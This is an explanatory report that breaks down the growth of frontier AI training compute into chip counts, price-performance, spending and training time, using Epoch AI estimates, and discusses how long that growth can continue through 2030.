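# Decomposing frontier AI compute growth into spending, hardware efficiency and training time

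## Training compute and the formulas that split its growth

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP in 2020, which is 3 followed by 23 zeros. The training compute of the largest models of their day has grown about four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

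Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that keeps a public database of these figures, splits the growth in training compute into factors. One version uses the number of chips, their speed and the length of training runs. Another uses spending, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, and training time. The split is useful because the factors have different limits. A company can triple its hardware budget in a year if its investors agree, but it can't simply choose to triple the computing speed it gets per dollar.

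The measurements go back to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), which estimated that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It attributed this growth more to rising chip counts and spending than to better hardware. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) used about ten times as many models, over 120, and estimated a doubling time of about six months.

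### Estimating compute when developers disclose little

Epoch counts only the final training run, which produces the released model, and leaves out experiments and failed attempts, mainly because developers rarely report them. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that a model's whole development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2. Leaving out the extra compute does not affect the growth rate if that multiple stays constant, but if labs now use relatively more compute on experiments, the final-run trend understates the growth of their total compute.

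When a developer publishes a model's design and the amount of training data, researchers can count the operations used in training. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives a rule of thumb for standard language models of six operations per parameter per token of training text. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. Two of the six operations compute the model's prediction, and the other four compute the adjustments.

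The other main method estimates compute from the hardware used and how long it ran. OpenAI disclosed that iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, equivalent to one Nvidia V100 chip running for 2,500 days. The V100's peak speed is 125e12 operations per second in a 16-bit number format. Epoch AI assumed that training used this format and achieved 30% of the peak speed, which gives 8.1e21 FLOP. The two methods tend to agree where both can be used. For AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, OpenAI's two estimates were within 10% of each other.

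Many frontier developers now publish neither set of details. In episode 37 of the podcast AXRP, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, explained how his team estimated the training compute of Google's Gemini Ultra. They based one estimate on guesses about how many of its own chips Google had available and how long the run lasted. They based a second on the benchmark scores Google had published, which they compared with the scores of models whose compute they already knew. The two estimates were similar, and the team settled on 5e25 FLOP, which Sevilla called a guess that could be off by a factor of five.

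Uncertainty on that scale is normal at the frontier. Epoch AI gives each entry a confidence label, with a 90% interval of a factor of three either way for "confident" entries, ten for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones, which include GPT-4. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI gives 2.1e26 FLOP in its table of notable models but 6.4e25 in its list of models above 1e25, a threefold difference. Estimates based on benchmark scores also can't be used to study how scores depend on compute, because they are calculated by assuming a relationship between the two.

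Errors like these affect a growth rate less than they affect any single entry, because independent errors scatter around the trend line and largely cancel. Errors in the same direction would not cancel. If every recent frontier estimate were five times too high, comparing endpoints six years apart would make true growth of 3.2x a year look like 4.2x.

### The headline trend and what moves it

Epoch AI bases its summary figure of 4–5x a year on models released between 2010 and May 2024. The figure is a judgement across several fits, and the fits differ:

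| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7–4.6x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9–5.7x |
| Frontier models, two AlphaGo systems excluded | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6–4.9x |
| Frontier models, AlphaGo systems included | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8–4.1x |
| Largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1–7.3x |

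"Notable" models are highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used. "Frontier" models are those that ranked in the top ten by training compute at release. The choice of ten makes little difference, because cut-offs from five to twenty all give growth estimates between 5.15x and 5.44x for the whole period.

The start date matters much more, because frontier growth slowed around 2018. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early deep-learning experiments were small relative to the available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly until they passed about 1e22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Language models went through a similar change later. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but much of that was catching up from a low base, and growth for the largest models slowed to about 5x a year once they reached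 the overall frontier in 2020.

The AlphaGo entries are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, Go-playing systems from 2017 that used most of their compute to simulate games. They used so much more compute than their contemporaries that including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower after. The 3.3x also depends on the shape of the fitted curve, which is a line with a bend in it. When Epoch AI allowed the line to jump suddenly as well as bend, it estimated recent growth at 4.35x with both systems still in the data.

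It is also uncertain whether AlphaGo Zero was an outlier. OpenAI's reported 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet implies that AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5e23 FLOP. Epoch AI's later table lists it at 6.5e20, less than a tenth of the compute used for a Google translation system the year before. Perhaps the lower figure leaves out the simulated games. If the lower figure is right, AlphaGo Zero would not distort the trend, which is another reason to prefer 4.2x to 3.3x.

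These differences compound, so four years at 3.3x multiply compute by about 120, while four years at 5x multiply it by 625. To check the middle of the range, Epoch AI projected compute forward from GPT-3 at 4x and 5x a year. Its estimate for GPT-4, 2e25 FLOP, fell between the projections of 1e25 and 3e25 for the model's release date. Its estimate for Gemini Ultra, 5e25, fell between projections of 4e25 and 8e25. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts compute growth for frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months.

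All of this uses public release dates, because outsiders seldom know when a training run began. Sevilla told AXRP that labs' internal models could be two to four times larger than the released ones at any given time.

### Three formulas for one quantity

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues use the hardware method in this form:

(1) Compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × time

FLOP/s is floating-point operations per second. Utilization is the share of peak speed that training actually achieves, typically 30–50% in large runs, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Peak speed depends on the number format, so a utilization figure must be used with the peak for the format it was calculated from. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 990e12 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, so 50% of the 16-bit peak is the same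 speed as 25% of the 8-bit peak.

Money enters through the price of the chips. Two definitions are needed. Hardware acquisition cost is the up-front price of the whole cluster, including servers, switches and cables as well as chips. Price-performance is the peak FLOP/s that one dollar of this hardware buys. Then:

(2) Compute = hardware acquisition cost × price-performance × utilization × time

This is formula (1) multiplied and divided by the price per chip. Cost is the number of chips times the price per chip, and price-performance is the speed per chip divided by that price.

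Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) supplies inputs for a worked example. It puts an H100 at $24,000–48,000 with its share of servers and networking, utilization at 20–60%, and the length of a leading run at 100 days. Take the midpoints, $36,000 and 40%, and a cluster of 100,000 chips:

- The cluster costs 100,000 × $36,000 = $3.6 billion.
- Price-performance is 990e12 ÷ 36,000, or 2.75e10 FLOP/s per dollar.
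- Multiplying the two gives a peak of 9.9e19 FLOP/s, of which training achieves 40%, or about 4.0e19.
- A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run performs about 3.4e26 FLOP.

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at 3.5e26 FLOP. The match is partly circular, because the 100-day figure is based in part on Grok 3. The estimate also varies widely with the budget fixed at $3.6 billion, from 1.3e26 FLOP with expensive chips and 20% utilization to 7.7e26 FLOP with cheap chips and 60% utilization.

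A third formula uses a different cost:

(3) Compute = amortized training cost × FLOP per dollar

A developer still owns the cluster when a run ends, though the hardware has lost some value. The amortized cost charges the run only for the value lost while it lasted, usually with electricity added. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten), which means about 28% in the first year. For runs of ordinary length they use an approximation:

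Amortized hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. If the example cluster is new when training starts, its 240 million chip-hours cost about $320 million before electricity, less than a tenth of the purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimate a wider gap for GPT-4, with $800 million to acquire the hardware and $40 million in amortized hardware and energy costs.

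"FLOP per dollar" in formula (3) is therefore a different quantity from price-performance, which measures computing speed per dollar. FLOP per dollar counts total operations, about 1.1e18 for each amortized dollar in the example, and already accounts for utilization.

### Where time gets counted twice

Suppose the example run lasts 200 days instead of 100. Compute doubles in all three formulas. In formulas (1) and (2), the chips and their purchase price stay the same and the time factor doubles. Formula (3) has no time factor, so the increase appears in the amortized cost, which rises from about $320 million to $640 million because the run uses twice the chip-hours.

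Growth in amortized cost likewise includes growth in training time, so multiplying the two counts longer runs twice. Cottier and colleagues found that amortized costs grew 2.4x a year, and they cite growth in training time of 1.2x a year. They divide 2.4 by 1.2 to estimate that cluster cost grew 2x a year, while their direct estimate from purchase prices is 2.5x. They attribute the difference to the two analyses covering different models, which suggests how much such estimates vary with the sample.

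The mistake is easy to make because it gives a result closer to the observed growth of 4–5x a year. With the 35% yearly improvement in hardware that Sevilla cites, the correct calculation is 2.4 × 1.35, or 3.2x a year. Including the extra factor of 1.2 raises this to 3.9x, which seems to close most of the gap. Other possible sources of the gap include faster number formats, better utilization and error in the cost trend, whose 90% interval runs from 2.0x to 2.9x.

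A good match can also be true by construction. For its 2025 projections, Epoch AI calculated the growth of investment by dividing the trends in price-performance and run length out of the trend in training compute, rather than by fitting it to cost data. This left about 3x a year for investment. The method is a sensible way to forecast a continuation of the historical trend, but multiplying the factors back together will always return the compute trend, so the match is no evidence that spending grew at that rate.

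### Why shares use logarithms

Because the formulas are products, growth factors multiply. If a developer doubles the number of chips and runs them 1.5 times as long, compute triples. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log(compute growth) = log(growth of factor A) + log(growth of factor B) + …

With base-10 logarithms, growth is measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) per year. Each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the sum of all the logarithms. Epoch AI calculates the contributions of chip numbers, chip speed and training time this way.

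Comparing percentages is misleading here, as an exchange on AXRP illustrates. Sevilla said that compute grows 4x a year while hardware efficiency improves by 35%, and called the first about five times the second. The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether it wasn't more like twelve times. Sevilla suggested thinking in OOMs. Growth of 4x a year is 0.60 OOM, and a 35% improvement, which is a factor of 1.35, is 0.13 OOM (Sevilla said roughly 0.12). The ratio is 4.6, so hardware improving at 35% a year would need 4.6 years to deliver what compute growth delivers in one.

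On these numbers, better hardware accounts for 0.13 ÷ 0.60, or about 22%, of the growth. The other 78% must come from larger budgets, longer runs and smaller factors not counted in the 35%, such as a move to 8-bit arithmetic.

The shares also depend on the formula used. If next year's chip is twice as fast and costs twice as much, the gain counts as better chips under formula (1) but as spending under formula (2), because a dollar buys no more speed than before. Both formulas are valid, so a share for "hardware" is hard to interpret without knowing whether it adjusts for the chip's price.

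## What drove past growth: chips, training time and money

The physical version of the split needs no prices, so it requires fewer assumptions. Epoch AI calculated it in 2024 from 63 frontier models released since 2018, excluding models adapted from existing ones. For each factor, it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the factor's value against release date, and the slope gives a yearly growth rate. It repeated the fits on 500 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the same models, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. If the slope changes a lot between samples, the result depends heavily on a few models.

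| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50–1.91x | about 40% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53x | 1.37–1.71x | about 33% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41x | 1.36–1.48x | about 27% |

The number of chips grew by 0.23 OOM a year, and the three factors together grew by 0.56 OOM a year. Over six years, these rates multiply the number of chips by about 23, the length of runs by 13 and the speed of each chip by 8. Moving from Nvidia's V100 to its H100 gives a developer an eightfold gain in speed.

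### Missing data and other weak points

The three rates multiply to only 3.65x a year, while training compute grew 4.17x. Some developers disclose how many chips they used but not for how long, and others the reverse, so Epoch AI fitted each line to a different subset of the 63 models. If it had used the same models throughout, the rates would have multiplied exactly to the growth rate of compute, because the least-squares slope of a sum of logarithms is the sum of their slopes. When Epoch AI multiplied the three factors for each model that had data on all of them, the product grew 4.27x a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17x.

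That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two figures share the same inputs for any model whose compute Epoch AI had estimated from its hardware. The missing growth, the gap between 3.65x and 4.27x, also affects the ranking of the factors. It amounts to 0.07 OOM a year, nearly half of what faster chips contribute. If all of it belonged to training time, longer runs would account for 40% of growth and extra chips for 36%. It is safer to say only that more chips and longer runs each mattered more than faster chips.

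The result held up in several other checks. Narrowing the sample to the top five models at release raised the share of growth attributed to the number of chips from 40% to 48%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Chip speed rises in steps as new generations replace old ones, so a smooth exponential may not describe it well. Epoch AI also fitted a step function and found about the same annual growth over the whole period.

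The start year matters only for chip speed, which grows 1.6x a year instead of 1.4x if the data begin in 2017. A likely cause is the arrival of tensor cores, circuits built for the matrix multiplications that dominate training. The P100 of 2016 had a 16-bit peak of 19e12 FLOP/s, and the V100, which has tensor cores, reached 125e12. Epoch AI uses a chip's speed in the number format the developer reports. If the developer doesn't report one, Epoch AI assumes the most likely format, usually 16-bit with tensor cores. A switch to a faster format therefore counts as a faster chip in this split.

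Epoch AI left utilization out of the table because only 22 models had estimates and the trend was weak. Among those models, utilization rose 1.1x a year, which would make it 7% of the growth. The models with complete data reach 4.27x without counting utilization, so its omission may not explain the shortfall, even though multiplying 3.65x by 1.1 gives 4.0x and would close most of it.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) supports the broad picture with a separate dataset, drawn from public information on about 500 computing clusters from 2019 to early 2025. In the ten fastest clusters at any time, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6x a year. Chips in general improved more slowly, by 1.38x a year in 16-bit arithmetic, probably because the leading clusters use the best chips available. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing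 capacity but includes about half of the clusters used for the 25 largest known training runs.

### What the training runs cost

Developers rarely publish what they paid, so Cottier and colleagues estimated costs from chip prices. They multiplied the price of a chip by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. By this estimate, an Nvidia A100 that sold for $15,000 in 2020 cost roughly $31,000 once installed in a cluster.

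The amortization formula then uses the hardware's value on the day training starts. If training starts two years after the chip became available, depreciation at 0.14 OOM a year reduces $31,000 to about $16,000. A 100-day run uses 2,400 of the year's 8,760 hours, so its amortized cost is $16,000 × 2,400 ÷ 8,760 × 0.32, or about $1,400 per chip. That is just under 5% of the purchase price, about the same as for GPT-4.

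Google's own chips, called TPUs, are harder to price because Google did not sell them. Cottier and colleagues estimated what a chip from each generation cost to manufacture and what a graphics chip of equal speed would have sold for, then took the geometric mean of the two. The result was about $5,000 per chip for each of the first four generations.

With these prices, the amortized cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4x a year between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Excluding models trained on TPUs raises the growth rate to 3.0x a year, but cuts the sample from 41 models to 22. Pricing the same chip-hours at cloud rental rates gave 2.5x a year. This doubled the estimated cost of the average run, but a constant markup doesn't change the growth rate. Assuming faster or slower depreciation also made little difference to the growth rate.

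Cost estimates for individual models are much less certain. Cottier and colleagues think their amortized estimates are within a factor of three or four of the true cost for models trained on graphics chips, and within a factor of five for those trained on TPUs. They could check very few of these estimates against real figures. The cost calculated from Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a language model released in 2022, is $1.98 million, compared with their estimate of $700,000.

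Other dollar trends differ widely, partly because they measure different things:

| What grew | Growth per year | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost of frontier runs, Cottier and colleagues | 2.4x (3.0x without TPUs) | late 2015 to 2023 | hardware value used up in the final run, plus energy |
| Acquisition cost of the clusters behind those runs, Cottier and colleagues | 2.5x | 2016 to 2023 | chips, servers and network, paid up front |
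| Acquisition cost of leading AI supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues | 1.9x | 2019 to early 2025 | the same, whether or not the cluster trained a known model |
| Training costs, Epoch AI dashboard | 3.5x | not stated | not stated |

Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why their 1.9x is below 2.4x. One is that training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year, which raises amortized cost even if clusters cost the same. This accounts for the gap but may overshoot it, since 1.9 × 1.4 is about 2.7. The other is the growing cost of research staff, which can't explain the gap because the 2.4x covers only hardware and energy.

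Measured growth also depends on the kind of cluster. The performance of company-owned clusters grew 2.7x a year, against 1.9x for public ones. In 2019 the fastest machine in the supercomputer data was Summit, a US government system for scientific research that cost about $200 million. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, at about $7 billion. A series that begins with expensive government machines like Summit will show slower growth than one that follows AI companies from their early, cheap training runs.

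The dashboard's 3.5x is the hardest to interpret. It appears beside a compute trend that starts in 2020, so it may cover the same years. But Epoch AI's list of training costs by model has GPT-3 at $2 million in May 2020 and Grok 4 at $500 million in July 2025, which is growth of 2.9x a year. If costs had grown 3.5x a year from GPT-3, a run in mid-2025 would have cost about $1.2 billion. This comparison uses only two models and rounded costs, but it is a reason to treat 3.5x as a high estimate for amortized cost.

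### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the price-performance of chips used in machine learning had doubled every 2.1 years, or grown about 1.39x a year. For graphics chips in general, it had grown more slowly, at about 1.32x a year. Both figures use 32-bit arithmetic because it has the longest run of data, although frontier developers had largely moved to 16-bit. The cluster data suggest a similar rate. If 16-bit performance grew 2.5x a year and hardware costs grew 1.9x, performance per dollar grew about 1.3x.

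A newer estimate is higher. Epoch AI divided the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, and found that performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation (90% interval 36–66%). This method gives more weight to chips that buyers spent more on.

Nearly all of that gain came after mid-2024. Until then, price-performance rose only 6% a year, because most of the money went to Nvidia's H100 and the closely related H200, whose prices barely fell. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, includes the GB200, which offers about 1.7 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, and the GB300, which offers about 2.3 times as much. By the second quarter of 2025, these two chips made up 60% of the spending in the data, and price-performance was roughly doubling each year. The 49% average therefore reflects a single change of chip generation,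 and a slightly earlier three-year window would have given a much lower figure. It is also based on chips sold, some of which were not yet running, so the gain can have had little effect on models released before 2025.

### Whether the physical and dollar figures agree

The growth in compute divided by the growth in amortized cost should roughly equal the growth in price-performance. The divisions that follow are this report's own rough calculations from published rates.

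The dashboard's figures imply that the compute a dollar buys grew about 1.4 times a year (5 ÷ 3.5), which agrees well with measured price-performance. The older pair of figures implies growth of 1.75 times a year (4.2 ÷ 2.4), a doubling every 15 months instead of roughly every two years.

Both results are uncertain. For the first, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for the compute trend, and dividing that range by 3.5 gives 1.1 to 1.7. For the second, the 90% interval is about 1.4 to 2.2 if the errors in the two trends are independent, which puts measured price-performance at the bottom edge. Still, the gap between 1.4 and 1.75 is large enough to need an explanation.

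A switch to shorter number formats is the likely explanation for the gap. Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation and a 32-bit operation as one FLOP each, so the switch raises measured compute without raising the cost. *Data on AI Models* attributes an eightfold improvement over ten years, or 1.23x a year, to lower-precision formats. Multiplying that by the 1.39x yearly improvement in 32-bit price-performance gives 1.71x, almost exactly the missing factor.

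This probably counts some of the gain twice. The 32-bit trend includes gaming cards, and one of them, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, had the best performance per dollar. The chips in training clusters improved much less in 32-bit arithmetic because their designers concentrated on shorter formats. Nvidia's K80, released in 2014, delivered 8e12 32-bit FLOP/s for $5,000. The H100, released eight years later, delivers about 66e12 for $30,000, or 1.4 times as much per dollar. In 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 delivers about 20 times as much per dollar as the K80 did in 32-bit, a gain of between 1.4x and 1.5x a year. This suggests that shorter formats raise the expected figure to perhaps 1.5x a year, and that something else must account for the rest.

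The move from 16-bit to 8-bit training is unlikely to explain the remaining growth. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) described 8-bit training as just emerging in May 2025, after the period these trends cover.

The bigger problem seems to be that the growth rates for compute and cost come from different samples. The 4.2x for compute leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, but Epoch AI's list of training costs includes them, at $500,000 and $600,000. No other 2017 model on the list cost more than $20,000. Including two such expensive models near the start of the series lowers the estimated growth in cost. With both systems included, one of Epoch AI's fits puts recent compute growth at 3.3x a year, and dividing that by the 2.4x growth in cost gives 1.4x.

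Epoch AI's earlier *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) ran into the same difficulty. It found that training costs grew about 3.1x a year across 124 systems but only 1.6x among the 25 that used unusually large amounts of compute. It attributed the difference mainly to early outliers such as the AlphaGo systems.

Average FLOP per dollar would also rise faster than the technology improved if more of the later frontier models ran on TPUs. By Epoch AI's figures, Gemini Ultra got about three times as much compute per dollar as GPT-4, largely because Google pays production cost for its chips while other developers pay Nvidia's margin. Dividing 4.2 by the 3.0x figure that excludes TPU models again gives 1.4, although a proper comparison would also exclude those models from the compute trend.

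Each of these corrections would close the gap by itself, so they can't all apply in full. A better test uses the same models for both trends. Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, both trained on graphics chips, compute grew 4.2x a year and cost grew 2.9x. Compute per dollar therefore grew 1.44x a year, about what the chip prices suggest. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result makes mismatched samples a more likely explanation for the gap than some unmeasured source of efficiency.

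Acquisition costs give another reason to suspect the samples, because using them can push the error in the opposite direction. Dividing 4.2x by 2.5x for cluster cost and 1.53x for training time leaves only 1.1x for price-performance. Cottier and colleagues used 1.2x for training time, from the wider group of notable models, which raises the result to 1.4x. Their two estimates of growth in cluster cost, 2.0x and 2.5x a year, already disagree, and using the frontier figure of 1.53x for training time widens the gap by lowering the first estimate to 1.6x. Combining factors from different studies can therefore give price-performance growth of 1.1x, 1.4x or 1.75x without any arithmetical mistake.

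### Spending as whatever is left over

Spending growth is often estimated without cost data, by dividing growth in compute by gains in chip efficiency. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) starts from compute that doubles every six months, or grows 16-fold in two years. In his version of Moore's Law, chip efficiency doubles over the same two years. This implies that spending grew eightfold in two years, or about 2.8x a year, which he rounds to a tripling. Epoch AI's 2023 cost study points to the same method, subtracting 0.12 orders of magnitude a year for price-performance from 0.7 for compute.

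This shortcut is reasonable for a rough answer, and 2.8x is inside the 90% interval for measured amortized cost. But the remainder includes everything the hardware figure leaves out. If developers switch to a shorter number format or improve utilization, compute rises at no extra cost, and the shortcut counts the increase as spending. The remainder also includes longer training runs, so a reader who takes 2.8x as growth in hardware purchases will overstate how fast companies' budgets grew. Any error in the compute trend also becomes an error in the spending estimate.

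The difference compounds quickly. Over eight years, 2.8x a year multiplies spending by about 4,100, and the measured 2.4x multiplies it by about 1,100.

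## How far each factor can keep growing

Training time has the clearest limit of the factors in formula (2). Epoch AI estimates that training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3–1.5). But a run that lasted years would end with outdated chips and methods, so beyond some length, a developer does better to start later.

### The longest worthwhile training run

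Suppose a developer has a fixed budget and must finish training by date T. It picks a start date S, then buys the best chips and uses the best training methods available on that date. Starting later leaves less time to train, T − S, but each dollar achieves more per day. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the result is:

Training achieved per dollar ∝ (T − S) × e^(gS)

Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives T − S = 1/g. Delaying the start of an L-day run by one day shortens its training time by a fraction 1/L but raises efficiency by a fraction g, where g is measured per day. When the run is longer than 1/g, the gain exceeds the loss, so the developer should start later.

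Epoch AI uses growth of 1.35x a year for hardware price-performance and 3x a year for algorithmic progress. The 3x rate means that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds each year. The combined growth rate g is then ln 1.35 + ln 3, or about 1.40 a year, which gives a training run length 1/g of 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, training runs would reach that length around May 2027. Both results are uncertain, with intervals of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the length and August 2025 to September 2029 for the date.

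Most of that uncertainty comes from algorithms. Hardware progress alone would put the limit at 40 months. Adding algorithmic progress of 2x a year, the low end of the estimate, shortens the limit to about 12 months, and 6x a year shortens it to just under six months.

Developers do not seem to have planned their runs this way. Across 95 past training runs, the average run used a chip model that was two and a half years old, which roughly halved the computing speed per dollar. If developers had been trading time against hardware quality, longer runs in a given year should have used less cost-effective chips, but nearly every year showed no such pattern. The formula's assumptions are also doubtful. New chips arrive in steps every year or two, so waiting a few weeks usually doesn't get a developer a better chip. Developers also keep their chips after a run, so buying them shortly before the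 deadline wastes less money than the formula implies.

This is strong evidence that the formula doesn't describe how developers make decisions. It is weaker evidence against 8.6 months as a ceiling, because reusing chips and hurrying to release a model both favour shorter runs. The longest of the 95 runs lasted six months.

That run did exceed a stricter limit of 5.4 months, which also treated growing budgets as a reason to wait. Epoch AI now leaves budgets out of its main estimate because developers can probably add newly bought chips to a run already under way. Developers may also be able to adopt better algorithms partway through a run. If so, they have less reason to wait for them, and the limit rises towards 40 months.

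If training runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow by 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6x, a year instead of 5x. Over four years, it would multiply by roughly 160 instead of 625. Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but the total speed of their clusters would have to grow 5x a year instead of 3.6x, and most of the extra growth would have to come from spending.

### Why spending might slow

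Edelman and Ho, of Epoch AI, argue that spending growth will slow because larger projects take longer. Investors don't know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so they are unlikely to pay for it all at once. They will more likely fund a tenfold increase, wait for the resulting products to reach customers, and then decide whether to fund the next one. Each round takes longer than the last because labs outgrow what they can rent or buy quickly:

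| What the lab needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | close to zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

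Lead time, from planning a project to deploying the model, grows by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in investment, and the delays accumulate. OpenAI's compute spending rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, or 2.2x. At that rate the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to push this back to about 2035.

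They are unsure how large the effect is, and allow that each tenfold increase might add only four months. Developers can sometimes build much faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data center in 122 days. Investors might also learn to judge a model's economic value from better benchmarks, without waiting for sales.

The argument also concerns a lab's total compute, so training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two by using a larger share of it. But a run that already uses a quarter of a lab's chips can grow only fourfold this way.

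### Spending and chip supply in 2026

Lab spending has not slowed so far. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Construction has kept pace too. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. Developers can build a gigawatt-scale site in about 2.1 years, near the low end of Edelman and Ho's range. But the sites that opened in 2026 mostly reflect decisions made in 2024, so a slowdown in new projects might not be visible yet.

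Construction plans suggest that growth in the largest sites may slow. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the largest site in November 2026 was Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach the equivalent of 6 million H100s in January 2028. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by then, though another site could be larger.

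The world's supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the leading labs' demand. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Labs' compute can grow faster than the total supply for a while if they take chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute therefore grew about 4x a year, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At the end of 2025, OpenAI held 10–15% of the operational total. The five labs with the most compute, which also include Anthropic, xAI and the AI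 divisions of Google and Meta, probably held less than half between them.

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. Their share reaches about 80% in five years. If the world's stock grows only 2.5x a year, in line with recent chip sales, their share reaches that level in three. After that, the labs could keep growing 4x a year only if total spending on AI chips and data centers more than doubled every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

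Borrowing does not seem to be the immediate obstacle. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction program that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Lenders committed $34.5 billion of this to a company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers. Lenders agreed to much of this before Anthropic's revenue rose to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, which suggests that investors will not wait for each step to pay off before funding the next.

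The lenders wanted protection, however. Broadcom, which supplies the chip systems, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centers' rent. Most of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without support pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are repaid last.

The case study covers one unusually fast-growing company whose suppliers could afford to take on some of the risk. Suppliers may now be less able to do this. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest data centers, was on course to exceed their cash inflows by the end of the year. The labs' revenue growth should also slow as they approach the size of the world's largest companies, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important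 number*.

### Combining the factors in a projection to 2030

In May 2025, Epoch AI projected the size of the largest training run each year by multiplying three factors. In the median case, the cluster costs about $3 billion at the start of 2025, investment grows about 3x a year, and price-performance grows 1.3x a year. Runs start at 100 days and initially lengthen by 13% a year. That rate is between no growth, which assumes competition forces frequent releases, and 31% a year up to a limit of nine months. Together, the three factors increase training compute by 3 × 1.3 × 1.13, or 4.4x a year, close to the 4.6x trend that the median scenario is meant to continue.

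Epoch AI wanted to predict how many notable models would pass the compute thresholds that regulators use. It first projected the largest training run, then distributed the other models below it in the pattern seen between 2010 and 2024, adjusted for how many it expected near the frontier. It also varied the total number of models released each year.

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Rough compute of largest run | Models above 1e26 FLOP by 2030 |
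|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off after current projects | $30 billion | 3e28 FLOP | 61 |
| Median: historical growth continues | $200 billion | 2e29 FLOP | 235 |
| Aggressive: investors expect widespread automation | $1 trillion | 1e30 FLOP | 528 |

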